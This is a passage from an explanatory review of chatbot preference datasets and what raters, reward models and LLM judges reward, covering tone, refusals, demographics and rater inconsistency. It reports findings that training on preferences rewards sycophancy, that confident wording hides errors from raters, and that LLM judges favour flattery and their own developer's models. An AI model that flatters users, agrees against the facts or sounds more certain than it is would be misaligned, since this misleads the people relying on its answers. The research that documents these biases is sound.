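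The features predict human choices fairly well. After the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, the features' average AUC across Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Reddit was 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the full text. The gap was much wider (0.59 against 0.79) on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early data on helpful and harmless replies, so short descriptions miss most of what mattered there.

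Movva and colleagues also compared their ten strongest features for each of five datasets with ten principles from an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI missed that Arena visitors liked headings and lists, and that they liked unsafe replies. The researchers were testing their own method, but their regressions also showed that many of the broader principles added information their features lacked.

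### Where datasets reward opposite traits

To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had an LLM judge look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each. Specific, direct answers did well in every dataset, but preferences about tone varied. Arena visitors strongly preferred an informal, expressive style with jokes, exclamation marks and emojis, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against that style. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit users, whose upvotes on other people's comments serve as the preference data, liked a critical stance that stressed harms, while Community Alignment raters disliked it.

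The datasets' disagreement over refusals matters more for safety. On Arena, refusing the user's request cut a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while in HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request cut it by 14 points. Arena visitors also favoured sexual content, even in pairs where neither reply was a refusal.

Strength can be low even when people clearly prefer a trait of this kind, because the trait is rare. In the Arena sample that Findeis and colleagues used, one reply was more offensive than the other in 70 of 10,000 pairs, so the strength was only 0.005. But visitors chose the more offensive reply in about 87% of those pairs. Anyone screening a dataset for safety should look at kappa as well as strength.

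Among PRISM participants, replies that declined to give an opinion on a controversial subject lost 14 points, and replies that asserted definite opinions lost 8. A neutral tone that avoided partisan language gained 9. Participants liked politeness and neutrality when the chatbot engaged with the subject, which fits the suspicion that respectful replies scored low in PRISM's controversial conversations because they didn't answer.

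The evidence on questions is less consistent. In HH-RLHF, giving advice instead of asking for clarification added about 7 points, and a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" added about 8. This supports distinguishing questions that follow an answer from those that replace one. In PRISM, however, Findeis and colleagues found a slight preference for closing questions, while Movva and colleagues estimated a 5-point loss for follow-up questions in general. Only Movva and colleagues held length constant, which matters because a closing question makes a reply longer.

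These conflicts may come from differences in the conversations rather than differences between Arena visitors and PRISM participants. The same person might enjoy a joke about a film and resent one about abortion. To test this, a study would have to show both groups the same conversations.

### Confident wording and agreement with the user

Earlier researchers usually picked one suspicious trait and tested it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied assertiveness by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the replies, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the replies sounded. The researchers then checked a subset of the replies for errors themselves.

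The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the reply sounded assertive. They also thought the cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that good replies may strike people as more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show that confident wording raises scores. The missed errors are stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone of those replies.

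This finding makes the table above harder to interpret, since factual correctness and confidence have almost the same strength on Arena. If people judge correctness partly by tone, a preference for correct replies and a preference for confident ones will be hard to tell apart in their votes. A chatbot trained on these votes could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The other early worry was agreement with the user. Hosking and colleagues cite work from the same year by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that training on preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement. Later results suggest that this depends heavily on the dataset. When two replies differed in how much they agreed with the user, the one that agreed more won about 65% of the time on Arena, 56% in PRISM and 52% in MultiPref, where raters were close to indifferent.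 When one reply agreed with the user despite being factually wrong, it won about 65% of the time on Arena but only about 32% in MultiPref. Few pairs differed in this way (5% on Arena and 2% in MultiPref), so the last two figures are rough.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) went beyond correlations by rewriting replies to change one trait while keeping the rest roughly the same. The traits were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To add jargon, for example, they turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs of replies, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and LLM judges.

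People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models were closer to people than the LLM judges were on sycophancy, but they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Averaged over all five traits, having more of a trait correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and moderately positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

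Raters aren't the only source of these habits. In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one reply used jargon, people had preferred it 54.4% of the time. That slight preference may only reflect better-informed replies containing more technical terms, but a reward model can still learn from it to score jargon highly. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses cut disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The exaggerated rewrites were often crude, though, and people may react differently to subtler flattery.

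### Correlated traits and biased judges

Outside such experiments, traits occur together. Findeis and colleagues found that replies marked as more factually correct on Arena also tended to be longer, more structured and more confident, with more examples. If people care about only one of these traits, the others will look popular too. Movva and colleagues hold word count constant, which rules out length as an explanation but not the other traits.

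Even a strong and reliable association may have nothing to do with what raters meant. In Community Alignment, replies that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The raters probably just wanted the question answered. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, the losing reply opened with a lecture on sustainable fashion. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant. Similarly, HH-RLHF raters penalised expressions of uncertainty by 14 points, perhaps because the chatbot was dodging questions it could have answered, but a reward model could learn that admitting doubt is always bad.

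The labels are also uncertain. Two of the *Feedback Forensics* researchers tested their judge by labelling ten traits in 101 Arena pairs. When they and the judge both found a difference, they agreed on its direction 88% of the time on average. For factual correctness, agreement was only 64%, although the two researchers agreed with each other on 90% of the cases they both considered relevant. The reported preference for correct replies is therefore one of the least reliable results in the table, while those for length and formatting are much more reliable.

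Replacing the judge can change the results a great deal. When Findeis and colleagues compared newer chatbots with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave GPT-5.1 Chat a strength of 0.03 for casual language, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 0.63. For politeness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges gave 0.47 and −0.22 respectively. Both judges showed some sign of favouring their own developer's models on certain traits, but the researchers could not rule out that the judges interpreted the traits differently. This test compared chatbots, not human choices. The same judge labelled all three datasets in the table, so a constant bias would not explain why raters rewarded politeness in PRISM but not on Arena. But the figure of 0.15 is only a rough measure of how much PRISM's raters favoured politeness.

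The risk is greater when an LLM judge chooses the better reply, because its own preferences then enter the training data. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 preferred replies from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. GPT-5.1 also strongly disfavoured replies that pointed to outside resources, though Reddit users rated such replies highly.

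### What this means for mixing datasets

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one reward model. When the datasets disagree, their relative sizes can decide what the chatbot learns. Findeis and colleagues report that one reply was more casual in 12% of Arena pairs and won 60% of them, while in PRISM one reply was more casual in 17% of pairs and won 35%. If a developer mixed 10,000 pairs from each, the more casual reply would win about 45% of the pairs that differ in this way, so the combined data would discourage casual language. With 30,000 Arena pairs and the same 10,000 from PRISM, it would win about 52%, so the data would slightly encourage casual language even though the raters' preferences in each dataset hadn't changed.

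A reward model's input includes the user's message as well as the reply, so it may learn that jokes suit some subjects and not others. This would resolve conflicts caused by differences in subject. It wouldn't help where two groups want different replies to the same message, unless the input also included information about who was asking.

It therefore makes sense to measure the same traits in every dataset before combining them, and to read examples where the results conflict. Movva and colleagues tested a targeted correction by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in up to 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was most active. A reward model trained on the original data picked the right reply in 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2, a standard test where guessing would give 25%. When trained on the data with the swaps, it scored 46.2%, and its performance on other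 subjects hardly changed. The swaps override the visitors' choices, which is easy to defend for toxic requests but harder for jokes or politeness.

Some conflicts remain even when the datasets are kept apart, because raters within a dataset also disagree. The largest penalty in Community Alignment was for prose, which lost to lists by 48 percentage points on average. Individual raters also differed more on this preference than on any other, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred prose.

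## How ratings differ between groups of people

Several research teams have recorded raters' age, ethnicity, politics or country and found that groups differ on average, sometimes by enough to change which chatbot ranks first. But a person's group is a poor guide to what that person will choose. If it were a better guide, a developer could use a short questionnaire to predict disagreements, such as whether raters prefer prose to lists, and recruit raters accordingly.

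### HUMAINE's comparison of 22 groups

In the largest of these studies, HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) sorts the participants into 22 overlapping groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and supplied those for this study. Prolific stands to benefit from their conclusion that developers need demographically balanced samples, but they have published the data, so others can check that conclusion.

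Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed chatbots at once. After at least three turns (the median was six), the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation, which includes tone and personality
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner.

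Sending both chatbots the same messages ensures that neither gets an easier conversation, but it may distort judgements of curiosity. If one chatbot asks whether the sister has given any sign of wanting contact and the user answers, the other chatbot receives an answer to a question it didn't ask.

The four specific questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 scales. Many of the scales measured much the same thing. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, which is above the maximum possible value of 1 and means the analysis couldn't separate the two. People seem to form a general impression of a chatbot and then report it on several scales.

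### A skill score with adjustments for each group

Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model so that a chatbot's score can depend on who is rating it. The advantage of chatbot A over chatbot B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here θ is a chatbot's overall skill, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the scale of one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are then

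P(A wins) = exp(η) / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = exp(−η) / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators and ν measures how readily people call a tie on that question. Suppose η is 0.5. If ties were impossible, A would win 73% of the time. If ν is 0.22, which gives 10% ties between equally good chatbots, A wins 67% of comparisons and ties 9%. If ν is 3.7, which gives 65% ties between equals, A wins only 28% and ties 62%, although its advantage is the same.

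Each group's adjustment starts close to zero and grows only as far as that group's choices support, which keeps a few unusual votes from being mistaken for a difference between generations. The researchers then weighted the groups by their share of the census population.

The formula adds the adjustments, so it assumes that being over 55 shifts a Democrat's preferences by the same amount as a Republican's. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. In the US, the interaction between age and politics explained only 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups, but the interaction between age and ethnicity explained 41%. In the UK, the interaction between politics and ethnicity explained 50%. Some of that is noise from small samples. For example, only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, so if their true tie rate were 10%, the measured rate would typically be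 about six points too high or too low. Tie rates also measure how often people chose between the chatbots, not which one they preferred, so the assumption remains largely untested.

### Age mattered more than politics or ethnicity

A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among Americans, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first with those aged 18 to 34 and fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

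Ranks exaggerate these differences. Many of the lower-placed chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in skill could move one of them several places. But this affects all three comparisons, so it doesn't explain why age stands out.

Conversation topics might explain part of the difference between age groups. Participants chose what to talk about, and Kirk and colleagues found that older people in PRISM talked more about elections and travel. A chatbot that gives good travel advice would then rank higher among older users even if age had no effect on taste. HUMAINE's participants also judged whole chatbots, so it is unclear from the results whether older people wanted more warmth, fewer lists or something else.

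Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots, but companies have since released newer ones. The paper is also inconsistent about communication style, giving first place to Gemini in one passage and to DeepSeek V3 in another. The finding that the order depends on the question asked will probably last longer than the ranking itself. Grok 3, for example, ranked second on reasoning and eighth on communication style.

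### What a tie can mean

Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. A tie on trust could mean that the two chatbots seemed equally trustworthy, or that nothing in the chat tested their trustworthiness. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and a chat about a recipe, for example, is unlikely to raise ethical questions. Some participants may also have had no opinion about what makes a chatbot ethical and clicked "tie" to move on.

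Raters may declare a tie because the two chatbots seemed equally trustworthy or because the conversations never raised the matter. Only the first kind of tie is evidence about the chatbots, but the formula treats both the same way and moves the two estimated scores closer together. A developer who trained on these judgements could therefore conclude, without good evidence, that chatbots hardly differ in trustworthiness.

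When PRISM participants rated their favourite opening reply on separate qualities, they could mark a quality as not applicable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that in unguided conversations they did this 21% of the time for whether the reply reflected their values and 19% for whether it covered several viewpoints. If they had only had a tie button, many of those answers might have looked like judgements that the replies were equal.

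In HUMAINE, older people were more likely to rate two chatbots as tied. The tie rate for overall winner rose from 9.7% among those aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over, and the tie rate for task performance rose from 32% to 39%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users find it harder to tell the chatbots apart on core usefulness. Older users may also just be more willing to call a tie. If so, the formula would underestimate how strongly they prefer one chatbot to another, because ν varies between questions but not between age groups.

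Communication style had the fewest ties of the four specific questions, at 17% to 20% in every age group. Someone who can't tell which chatbot reasons better can often still tell which is nicer to talk to. Voters may therefore rely on tone more than they realise when choosing an overall winner.

### How the choice of raters changes the winner

A shift in rank matters more if it leaves somebody with a worse chatbot. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens using PRISM's census-matched samples from the US and UK. They drew panels of raters at random, found the chatbot each panel rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited everyone else. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over.

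Smaller panels were more likely to pick a chatbot that the population liked less. In the US, all-male panels made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels seemed to make better choices than mixed ones for the population as a whole, but those choices left non-white participants worse off.

An average can hide such a loss. Suppose three-quarters of a population give chatbot A 70 and chatbot B 66, while the other quarter give A 58 and B 66. A wins on average, 67 to 66, even though the minority rate it eight points lower than B and the majority rate it only four points higher. A panel drawn only from the majority will pick A more reliably than a mixed panel, which may be what happened with the all-white panels.

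Many people preferred another chatbot to the most popular one. In the US sample, the most popular chatbot was the participant's favourite in 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually alongside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance but short of a majority. The lack of a majority helps explain why some theorists would choose by a weighted draw, known as a maximal lottery, instead of declaring one winner.

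Rankings also varied with geography. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this may be chance, because random samples of 100 people produced very noisy rankings of the top ten. Differences in topic can't fully explain why people disagree, because Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who had opened with virtually the same message, such as "Does God exist?"

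### Preferences that the replies don't let people express

Raters can't show a preference for something that none of the replies offers. For example, if both replies about the estranged sister are secular, a religious rater can't choose one that appeals to faith.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common this problem is. The team, mostly from Meta, also built the Community Alignment dataset. They first surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as gift ideas or help with a speech, and chose among four replies to each.

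One reply was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers picked the other three to differ in values. Most sets ranged either from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, or from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions), with a balanced reply in between.

Next, 21 chatbots answered the same requests. In English, almost all of them leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, while people's choices spread in every direction from the middle. Zhang, Milli and colleagues calculate that the chatbots matched the preferences of only 41% of people. They counted a person as matched if that person's choices were, on average, at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest chatbot scores on the two scales.

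Most of the variation in the values people wanted in a reply was within countries. The five national distributions looked similar, perhaps because the requests were everyday and non-political, so knowing that someone was Brazilian or French would have helped little in predicting which values they wanted.

The 41% figure needs some caution because it leaves out every case where a participant chose the default Llama reply. Those cases made up 61% of choices in the US and 35% in India, so Americans usually picked the kind of reply that chatbots already give. The researchers excluded them because the default reply tended to duplicate one end of the scale, but this leaves little data on each person. A US participant saw about 14 sets on these two scales and would have had only five or six choices left to score. With so few choices, someone who picked at random could easily end up far from the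 middle, so people's values probably vary less than the survey suggests.

A training experiment gives firmer evidence that the replies on offer limit what a chatbot can learn. The researchers took opening messages from PRISM and had GPT-4o simulate a rater who always chose the more traditional reply. They did the same for the other three kinds of values. Training on these choices hardly changed Llama's behaviour when the candidates were PRISM's original replies. When the candidates were instead four replies written together by one chatbot, which was told to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned versions beat the original Llama about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, which may have inflated those figures, but it did so in both conditions. The simulated rater's tastes were also the same in both, so the improvement must have come from the replies on offer.

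The instruction works because it makes the replies in a set differ from one another. Compared with ordinary sampling, it raised the share of four-reply sets containing a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented reply from 30% to 53%. Giving a single chatbot this instruction was more effective than using 21 different chatbots, as PRISM did.

Community Alignment uses the same technique. Its 3,603 raters, a different group from the YouGov respondents, made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 shared messages, so researchers can see how people disagree about identical replies. This is rarely possible in PRISM and HUMAINE, because participants wrote their own messages.

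### Earlier evidence from judgements of safety

The earlier *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had much more overlap between raters, with 123 Americans judging the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Most annotation projects at the time used three to five raters per conversation. The researchers removed 19 people who had rushed or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements of each conversation. Because every rater judged every conversation, differences between groups could not come from differences in topic.

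Each rater answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" meant the rater had judged the conversation unsafe. Just over 60% of the judgements were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. The majority of raters disagreed with Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert ruled the conversation unsafe and the majority ruled it safe. The experts also wrote Google's rating guidelines, so they may have applied stricter rules rather than noticed more problems.

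The group with the most agreement depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, while White raters agreed most by the share who picked the most popular answer. The second measure isn't corrected for chance, so a group whose members nearly all say "safe" will score well on it. With only 22 Latine and 25 White raters, a few unusual people could also have changed the result.

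### What a demographic label can predict

Suppose 60% of older raters and 40% of younger ones prefer the sympathetic reply about the sister. Guessing each rater's choice from their age would be wrong 40% of the time, even though most survey researchers would call the gap between the groups large. A chatbot that always gave older users sympathy would disappoint 40% of them.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters' demographic groups help predict how individual raters label toxic content. Adding components for these groups to models of individual raters did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average also holds for its members. According to *Beyond Consensus*, group identity tends to matter more for socially charged material than for tasks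 such as judging sentiment or the similarity of two words.

The same limit appears in chatbot ratings. Chen and colleagues built a model that used only the replies to predict which of two a PRISM participant would score higher, and it was right 65.8% of the time. Adding demographics and previous experience with chatbots lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, probably because the model picked up patterns that didn't hold for new people. Adding what participants had written about their other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 points. Switching to a better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

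This doesn't contradict HUMAINE, because with more than 23,000 people, a slight tendency in each age group can produce a clear difference in averages while predicting very little about any one person. Demographic labels are therefore useful for checking whether a rater pool has left a group out or whether a chatbot serves older people badly, but much less useful for personalising replies.

Telling a language model a rater's demographics has mixed effects on how well its labels agree with human ones. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), language models labelled texts after reading a description of a human rater. On one task, including the rater's politics and LGBTQ status raised a Mistral model's agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.276 to 0.323. Across all five tasks, agreement was highest with a few well-chosen attributes and fell when the models received the full list.

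*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years for blind comparisons of four chatbots. One chatbot's instructions included the participant's demographics and, in some cases, a summary of their past preferences. Participants chose its opening reply 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for a generic chatbot. Its shorter replies account for much of this gap, so the descriptions themselves may have done no harm. Participants chose a chatbot trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together 28.5% of the time and one trained to adapt to each person's own ratings 31.8% of the time, though the difference between these two was at the edge of statistical significance.

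People seem to have lasting individual tastes. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average participant scored a reply 0.23 standard deviations higher when it was one standard deviation longer than its rivals, and that this effect varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the effect follows a bell curve, as their model assumes, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter reply, other things being equal.

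It is hard to identify which people have different tastes. When the researchers estimated each person's tastes from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations that included real differences of the estimated size gave correlations nearly as low, because a median of six conversations per person is too few to measure individual tastes reliably. The median in Community Alignment is 26, which should help if people judge replies consistently over time.

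## Whether the same person gives the same rating twice

Personalising a chatbot only makes sense if a person who likes a reply today would also like it next week. Most preference datasets can't be used to test this, because the same person rarely sees the same reply twice. PRISM contains some accidental repeats, since people often send chatbots the same short messages and get the same short answers.

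In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used these repeats to argue that many ratings don't reflect real preferences. They found some people whose scores were very unstable. But their estimates of how common this is are much less reliable, because most of the pairs they counted as inconsistent weren't repeats of the same reply.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

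The researchers used embeddings to find 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored near-identical material. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point slider, and 136 pairs (20%) were inconsistent.

Only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same message and the same reply. In the others, the person may have liked one reply more. Ghafouri and colleagues also set aside 21 pairs in which two different chatbots had produced the same text, which left 44 exact repeats. Scores within these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with a mean of 35. One user gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

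The researchers left out every gap under 15 points, so the mean gap of 35 points covers only people whose ratings differed by at least 15. The researchers don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, so we can't tell whether the 44 cases are typical or rare.

Some of the repeats may come from a single occasion. After the opening message, PRISM showed two replies from the same chatbot side by side, and a chatbot can easily give the same reply twice to a short message. Someone who sees two identical replies might move one slider further because the task seems to require different scores. This can't explain all three scores for "Hello", since no screen showed more than two replies from one chatbot. The slider also adds noise, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the nine PRISM examples that the study prints include a score of exactly 50, so some people may have left the slider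 in the middle.

### Four explanations for an unstable score

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories, drawing on decades of research into surveys and decisions.

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers anyway | 25 (57%) | "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
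| Measurement artifact | The person misread the task or wasn't paying attention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Unsettled genuine preference | The person has a real view that isn't yet firm | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, many of their answers looked almost random. Later researchers found that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that results change a lot when a survey offers "don't know".

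The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, instead of looking up one they already have. They use whatever considerations come to mind, so the wording of a question can change the answer. For example, a treatment sounds better when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. Similarly, a rater reading reply B to the message about the sister might notice its sympathy one day and its failure to answer the question another day. Unlike non-attitudes, these ratings still carry some information, because they show which considerations matter to the rater.

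It is hard to tell from a score alone which category applies, so Ghafouri and colleagues relied heavily on the content. They classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and other small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 that involved opinions, values or creative tasks. This result was nearly guaranteed, although they see it as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about the exchange, and small talk was their main example. But a faultless greeting could reasonably get 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is unremarkable. Someone who switched between these two readings of the slider would give inconsistent ratings because of the scale, even if their opinion of the greeting never changed.

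### Where the 56% figure comes from

The study also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. A few people could have supplied most of the consistent pairs, but a simpler explanation is that the median comes from a much larger pool, used in one of the appendix's robustness checks. That check uses the same similarity cutoff and covers 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. The reported mean gap of 23.7 points also seems to come from this pool. If 80% of pairs had differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have needed to differ by nearly 60 on average to produce that mean.

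The larger pool probably consists mainly of different replies to the same message. PRISM's four opening replies make six pairs, so about 8,000 conversations give at most 48,000 pairs, and fewer when chatbots failed to answer in time. If so, a person who gave one chatbot 80 and another 40 for the same question counted as inconsistent, although PRISM had asked people to compare those replies. The 56% figure is therefore poor evidence that typical raters contradict themselves.

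### Similar requests with different harm scores

The study's other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans rated the harm of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Each person rated every request only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for seven pairs of similar requests. In 240 of the resulting 673 pairs of scores (36%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

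Many of the requests differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected mostly borderline ones. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be more harmful than the other. For example, one asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. Raters who scored the second request much higher were doing what the researchers expected, but such cases make up about 106 of the 240, going by the appendix.

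The three remaining pairs are more informative, because the researchers considered the two requests in each pair equivalent. Here 17% of score pairs differed by more than 30 points, and another 12% by 16 to 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average score for this pair also fell, from 80 to 65, so raters in general may have found the first wording more reckless, which makes the pair an imperfect test of consistency.

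The pair about finding security flaws in an app is better evidence. The two averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. Many raters seem to have had no firm idea of how harmful the request was. However, all of this rests on three pairs that a single researcher judged to be equivalent. A follow-up survey reused the app security pair but had only 15 participants, two of whom shifted by 15 points or more.

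Judging harm also differs from judging tone. People may lack the expertise to judge whether a technical request is harmful, but they don't need expertise to tell whether a reply is kind. On the other hand, Li and colleagues gave raters an example for each end of the harm scale, and kindness has no such obvious endpoints. No one in either dataset scored the same reply twice for compassion or respect, so we don't know whether ratings of these qualities are more or less stable than ratings of harm.

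### What removing inconsistent raters does

To see whether unstable ratings affect the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within a theme / expected variance in a random set of that person's scores

A value of 1 means the person's scores for a theme are as spread out as a random selection of their scores. The researchers split the raters at the median and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher. They then simulated panels of five raters, using a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. According to the paper's summary, removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of requests and shifts the mean rating by more than 13 points.

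The published figures of 18.6% and 13.2 points both seem too high. In the appendix, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) flipped when the panels came only from the consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% matches these two results added together. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would shift the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The study also doesn't report how many labels would flip after removing a random half of the raters, so some of the 17 may have flipped by chance.

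More basically, the measure treats any spread in a rater's scores as inconsistency. Requests on the same theme can be mild or severe, so a careful rater should give them different scores. Because scores can't go above 100, the measure also makes strict raters look more consistent than lenient ones. Suppose a lenient rater gives five requests 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A strict rater who sees each request as 30 points worse gives 90 once and 100 four times. The lenient rater's variance is 200 and the strict rater's is 16, although neither has contradicted themselves.

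Dividing by each person's usual variance corrects for some of this, but not if strict raters reach the top of the scale mostly in the more harmful themes. Removing "inconsistent" raters may therefore mostly remove lenient ones, which would explain why it changes labels near the threshold. A developer who tried it could make a chatbot refuse more often while believing they had only cleaned the data. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographics, politics and personality hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers couldn't screen these people out in advance.

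### Steady raters who mean different things

Even raters who give the same ratings every time can cause problems if they interpret the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and always choose the reply that gives advice, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and always chooses the reply that offers sympathy. Similarly, one rater may take "respectful" to mean deferential and another may take it to mean frank. Survey researchers call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

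Consistency checks can't detect when raters understand a word differently, because each person applies their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the question, or testing statistically whether an item works differently across groups. Checking this is useful before personalising a chatbot, because raters who only understood a word differently need a clearer question instead of different replies.

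### Wavering can look like disagreement

Unstable preferences also make disagreement between people harder to interpret. Suppose four raters have the same preference, each choosing reply A three times in four and reply B one time in four. At least two of them would still disagree on 68% of such pairs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from individual taste rather than annotation errors. Besides length, unclear requests and errors, the causes of disagreement include formatting (20% of disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2), aesthetic taste in creative writing (14% and 22%) and how technical a reply should be (10% in both). In MultiPref, another 20% involved two replies that refused the request in different ways. These are plausible matters of taste, but one person could also easily judge them differently on another occasion.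 The researchers had several people judge each pair instead of asking the same person again, so their data can't show whether a rater's preferences last.

Using an LLM judge in place of human raters can hide their disagreements. In the same study, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where people clearly disagreed and 73% of the pairs where they agreed. A separate test used vague requests, where a chatbot can ask what the user means or cover several possible meanings. On average, the judge gave the clarifying questions 6.9 out of 10 and the broader answers 8.5. A developer who relied on this judge would get a clear signal against asking clarifying questions, even where users disagreed.

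### When more than one reply is acceptable

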